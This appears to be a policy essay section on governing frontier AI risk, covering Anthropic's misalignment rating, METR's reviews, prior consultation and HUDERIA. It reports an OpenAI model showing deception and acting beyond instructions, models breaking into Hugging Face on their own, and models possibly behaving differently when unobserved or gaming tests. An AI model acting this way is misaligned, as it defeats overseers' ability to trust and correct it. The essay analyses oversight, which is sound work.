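Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous use had had a gap for eleven months. Even a long, carefully reasoned report doesn't protect against a filter that covers less than the company thinks.

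METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

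That reasoning makes the "low" rating less secure than it sounds. A bank with an empty vault has a low risk of a large robbery even if its locks are bad, but the risk rises as soon as money arrives. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do much damage, the risk has to be assessed again for each more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Examples redacted from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so an outsider who read only that version would have formed too favourable an opinion of the monitoring. The same could happen with a redacted DPIA.

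METR's access has since improved. From October, six of its staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up its veto over their published risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that the redactions existed and describe the important ones.

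METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with the wider access, again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, and found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A threshold works only if somebody other than the developer can say when a model has crossed it. Anthropic had also changed its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, but it shouldn't be the only one to judge them.

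Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the companies they review, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties and an office building shared with some AI company staff. But it has also published unwelcome conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and expected the company to revise the text. This is evidence of independent judgement but not of power, since METR can review a company only when invited, whereas the ICO could order Snap to hand over a document.

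### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

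Public examples of an assessment stopping a product before launch are rare. Neither the Dutch advice against Copilot nor the evaluation of completed FRAIAs provided one. OpenAI abandoned a planned release because of how the model behaved in tests, which is strong evidence that the assessment mattered.

This is still OpenAI's own account of its decision, which it confirmed only after The Wall Street Journal reported it. Jain's remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" doesn't specify the standard. Without knowing the standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed it badly or narrowly, or whether OpenAI would apply it equally to a model it needed more urgently. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

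A developer that decides not to release a model may still use it inside the company. Jain said that OpenAI wanted internal development to be safe too. An employee can give an unreleased model access to valuable code or computers. Under the Code, the report to the AI Office is due when a developer puts a model on the market, so the developer may never submit one for a model that fails its tests. Regulators would then see reports on the models that passed and could miss the failures they would learn most from.

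### Prior consultation

The GDPR requires a company to consult the regulator before it starts processing personal data if its own assessment finds that the risk remains high after safeguards. A similar duty for frontier AI could give a government time to object before a dangerous model is in use. But governments can't copy the duty unchanged because, as Snap's case showed, it depends on the company's own rating of the remaining risk.

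For frontier models, the trigger should be one a developer can't dispute, such as the amount of computing used in training or the result of an agreed test. The Code comes close, since it requires a report on every model it covers, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. A waiting period would also have to start before the company uses the model widely inside its own systems, because some of the risks METR reviewed could already arise during that internal use.

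The GDPR's consultation timetable is too slow for frontier AI. It allows 14 weeks for complex cases, which is longer than the time between OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra and its release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The regulator's capacity is also limited. Suppose, for illustration, that developers released 40 such models a year and that four people spent eight weeks on each. That makes 1,280 working weeks, about four fifths of what 36 people can do in a year if each works 44 weeks. The AI Office would have few people left for investigations. A workable version would start the consultation before a large training run, once the developer has chosen its tests and limits, and end with a short check of the results. Minor updates could go ahead without consultation.

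Developers can object that delaying a release also harms people. A model that finds security flaws helps those who repair them as well as attackers, and a competitor in another country may not wait. These are good reasons to set short deadlines and give defenders early access. They are less convincing as reasons to reject consultation itself, since OpenAI abandoned a planned release without any regulator asking it to.

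### A regulator's power to demand every version

The ICO learned most about Snap by comparing all the versions of its DPIA, since the last one alone would not have shown the earlier "high" rating. In the EU, the AI Office can now demand documents and access to models. Under California's SB 53, the state receives summaries and incident reports, which are much less useful for learning what a company changed shortly before a release.

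Versions of an assessment help only if developers keep them, so a rule for frontier AI should require developers to keep dated copies of each risk assessment, the test results behind it, and the reasons for any change to a threshold, including for models that never reach the market. The rule should also cover instructions and chat messages in which staff discuss the results. Otherwise a developer could put little in the report and keep its reasoning elsewhere, as Snap did.

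Regulators also need to know when to request documents. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The new whistleblower channel could help, because an employee who saw a rating change overnight can tell the AI Office which document to request.

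The main drawback is the need for secrecy. A complete file on a frontier model may contain details that would help someone get around its safeguards or build a rival, so a leak from the regulator could do more harm than a leak of Snap's DPIA. The AI Office would have to protect such files about as well as the developer does, and its staff could read the most dangerous parts on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

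### Tests paid for by buyers, with public ratings

Microsoft took the Dutch tests of Copilot seriously because SURF and SLM represented customers it did not want to lose. METR does not represent customers, so it lacks this leverage. Governments have it because they buy frontier models for their own offices, and they could make independent testing and publication of the results a condition of every large contract.

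Buyers would need evaluators to have a different kind of access from the Dutch testers, who worked from outside Microsoft. Outside testers can't determine whether a model would behave differently without signs that it was being observed. Evaluators need versions of the model without its safeguards, records of how the developer trained it, and logs of its work inside the company. The contract should also let the buyers choose the evaluator, so that the developer can't pick a lenient one.

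The Code already requires outside evaluation. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption is sensible for a small variation on a tested model, but the second is awkward because qualified evaluators are probably hardest to find for new and unusual dangers. A fund paid for by buyers could train more evaluators.

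*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a deeper objection. There are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Good scores may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the tests. The Dutch testers could check Copilot against a folder of articles they knew, but there is no comparable reference for checking a model's intentions.

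Cotra concludes that the evidence itself should be public, so that people can develop standards by arguing over it. Public ratings should then also cover each claim separately, with the evidence and the date, because a bare "low" from METR would add little to the same rating from Anthropic. When the next model arrived, readers could see what had changed, much as they could with the Dutch updates on Copilot.

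### Consulting the people affected

The most serious frontier risks could affect everyone, but asking the public how likely a model is to escape control would produce very poor estimates. A developer could therefore claim that its specialists already represent the public.

But the specialists' knowledge doesn't settle what chance of a disaster is acceptable, or who may accept it on behalf of others. Residents chosen by lot could discuss both questions without learning dangerous details, such as how to make a poison. They should do so when a developer sets its limits, because they can influence little once a model is finished. The developer should then publish what they said and what changed as a result, as the Scottish Government could do for its school guidance.

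Users have direct knowledge of some other risks. The Code's compulsory list includes harmful manipulation, and a teenager who has talked to a chatbot every evening for a year knows something about this that a laboratory test may not capture. The Code mentions interviews, surveys and community consultations as possible sources of information, including on vulnerable groups. Consulting users should be compulsory for products that many children use, though it can't replace measuring effects that people don't notice, such as covert persuasion.

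### Severity and harm that can't be repaired

Frontier AI rules already make some use of remediability, the part of severity that concerns whether anyone can repair the harm. The Code lists difficulty of reversal among the characteristics that can add to a systemic risk, and Anthropic makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from the internal use of its models. SB 53 does not make this distinction. It puts 50 deaths and $1 billion in property damage in the same category, although only the property can be replaced.

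The test would need two changes. It would have to cover decisions as well as injuries, and it would have to treat the same flaw as more serious in a model that anyone can download. A developer that offers a model through its own servers can switch it off, but it can't recall copies of its weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them or a thief has stolen them.

Assessors would also have to ask how soon somebody would notice a problem. A gap in a filter is easy to close, yet the one in Anthropic's filter lasted eleven months. If a dangerous recipe gets through on the first day, closing the gap later does not undo the harm. On a useful form, assessors would estimate the time to detect a harm and the time to stop it, and would classify the harm as repairable only if both are shorter than the time it takes to become permanent.

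Used alone, the test would be too strict, because every death is irreversible and no useful medicine or car could pass it. It works better when assessors also consider how many people could be harmed and how probable the harm is, using scales that must extend far enough to register rare disasters. It may be most useful for deciding the order of release, with a small group of users getting access before the public, and access through the developer's servers coming before any release of the weights.

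### HUDERIA, a combined method

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, has tried to combine several of these parts in one assessment. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the HUDERIA method in November 2024 to support the organisation's new convention on AI. The name refers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The method is guidance, and countries may use a different one.

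The assessors first describe what the AI system is for, how its makers built it and where people will use it, and look for warning signs, such as users who are children or a decision that nobody can appeal. They use this to decide how much work the rest of the assessment deserves, and may already conclude that the organisation shouldn't use AI for the task. They then identify the people affected and plan how to involve them. Next, they assess the harm to each right by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally, they plan how to avoid the harm or, failing that, reduce it, restore what people lost or compensate them. They repeat the process as the system or its surroundings change.

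HUDERIA would cover much of what the DPIA, HRIA and CRIA do separately if it were applied to the school's homework chatbot. It also covers damage to democracy, including the small shifts in voters' opinions that a DPIA's risk matrix barely captures.

A frontier model would be harder to assess this way. HUDERIA starts with a particular use and its context, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, which is why the Dutch attempt to complete a FRAIA on Copilot failed. Assessors could choose a few important uses, but no developer would propose help with a weapon as one of them. HUDERIA also doesn't include tests of whether a model could give such help, though assessors could use the results of such tests to consider who would be harmed and whether anyone could repair the harm. A convincing trial on a generative model would have two teams assess the same product independently, to see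 whether they find the same harms and rate them similarly.

### The case for separate assessments

A serious argument against combining these assessments is that they require different expertise. A privacy lawyer can't judge whether a model makes a virus easier to build, and a virologist may know nothing about how a benefits office treats people who write poor Dutch. Teams filling in the Dutch questionnaires had the most trouble with questions outside their expertise. A combined assessment could also easily become so long that nobody reads all of it.

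Rights assessments and tests for dangerous capabilities also need different degrees of openness. A rights assessment benefits from publication and from long conversations with the people affected. A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain instructions for building one, so that material needs to stay secret. If both were in one document, developers could use the dangerous material as a reason to withhold all of it, and they have commercial reasons to do so.

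A capability test can set a limit that stops a model's release, while a human rights assessment compares many kinds of harm without offsetting them against benefits. If the two were combined into one score, a good result on biological weapons might hide a poor one on discrimination. A narrow law is also easier to pass and enforce, which may be one reason California was able to enact SB 53.

These are good reasons to keep the tests and teams separate, but weaker reasons for the teams never to meet. The Code requires an assessment of manipulation, which also bears on freedom of thought and, when the user is 13, on children's rights. Both teams need the number of users, the incident records, and an honest account of which safeguards work. Grok's images of real people resulted from a failure of the model's safeguards and violated the rights of the people in the photographs. If each team had left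 the problem to the other, both could have missed it.

A developer could keep its capability and rights assessments separate but base one release decision on both. Under the Code, it must already make named people responsible for overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers developers a checklist for assigning these responsibilities. The executive who decides on a release could be required to sign both the capability report and the rights assessment, and to answer in writing any objection from either team. Each team could then use its own methods and keep its own information confidential, but the developer could not leave out either assessment to meet a launch date.
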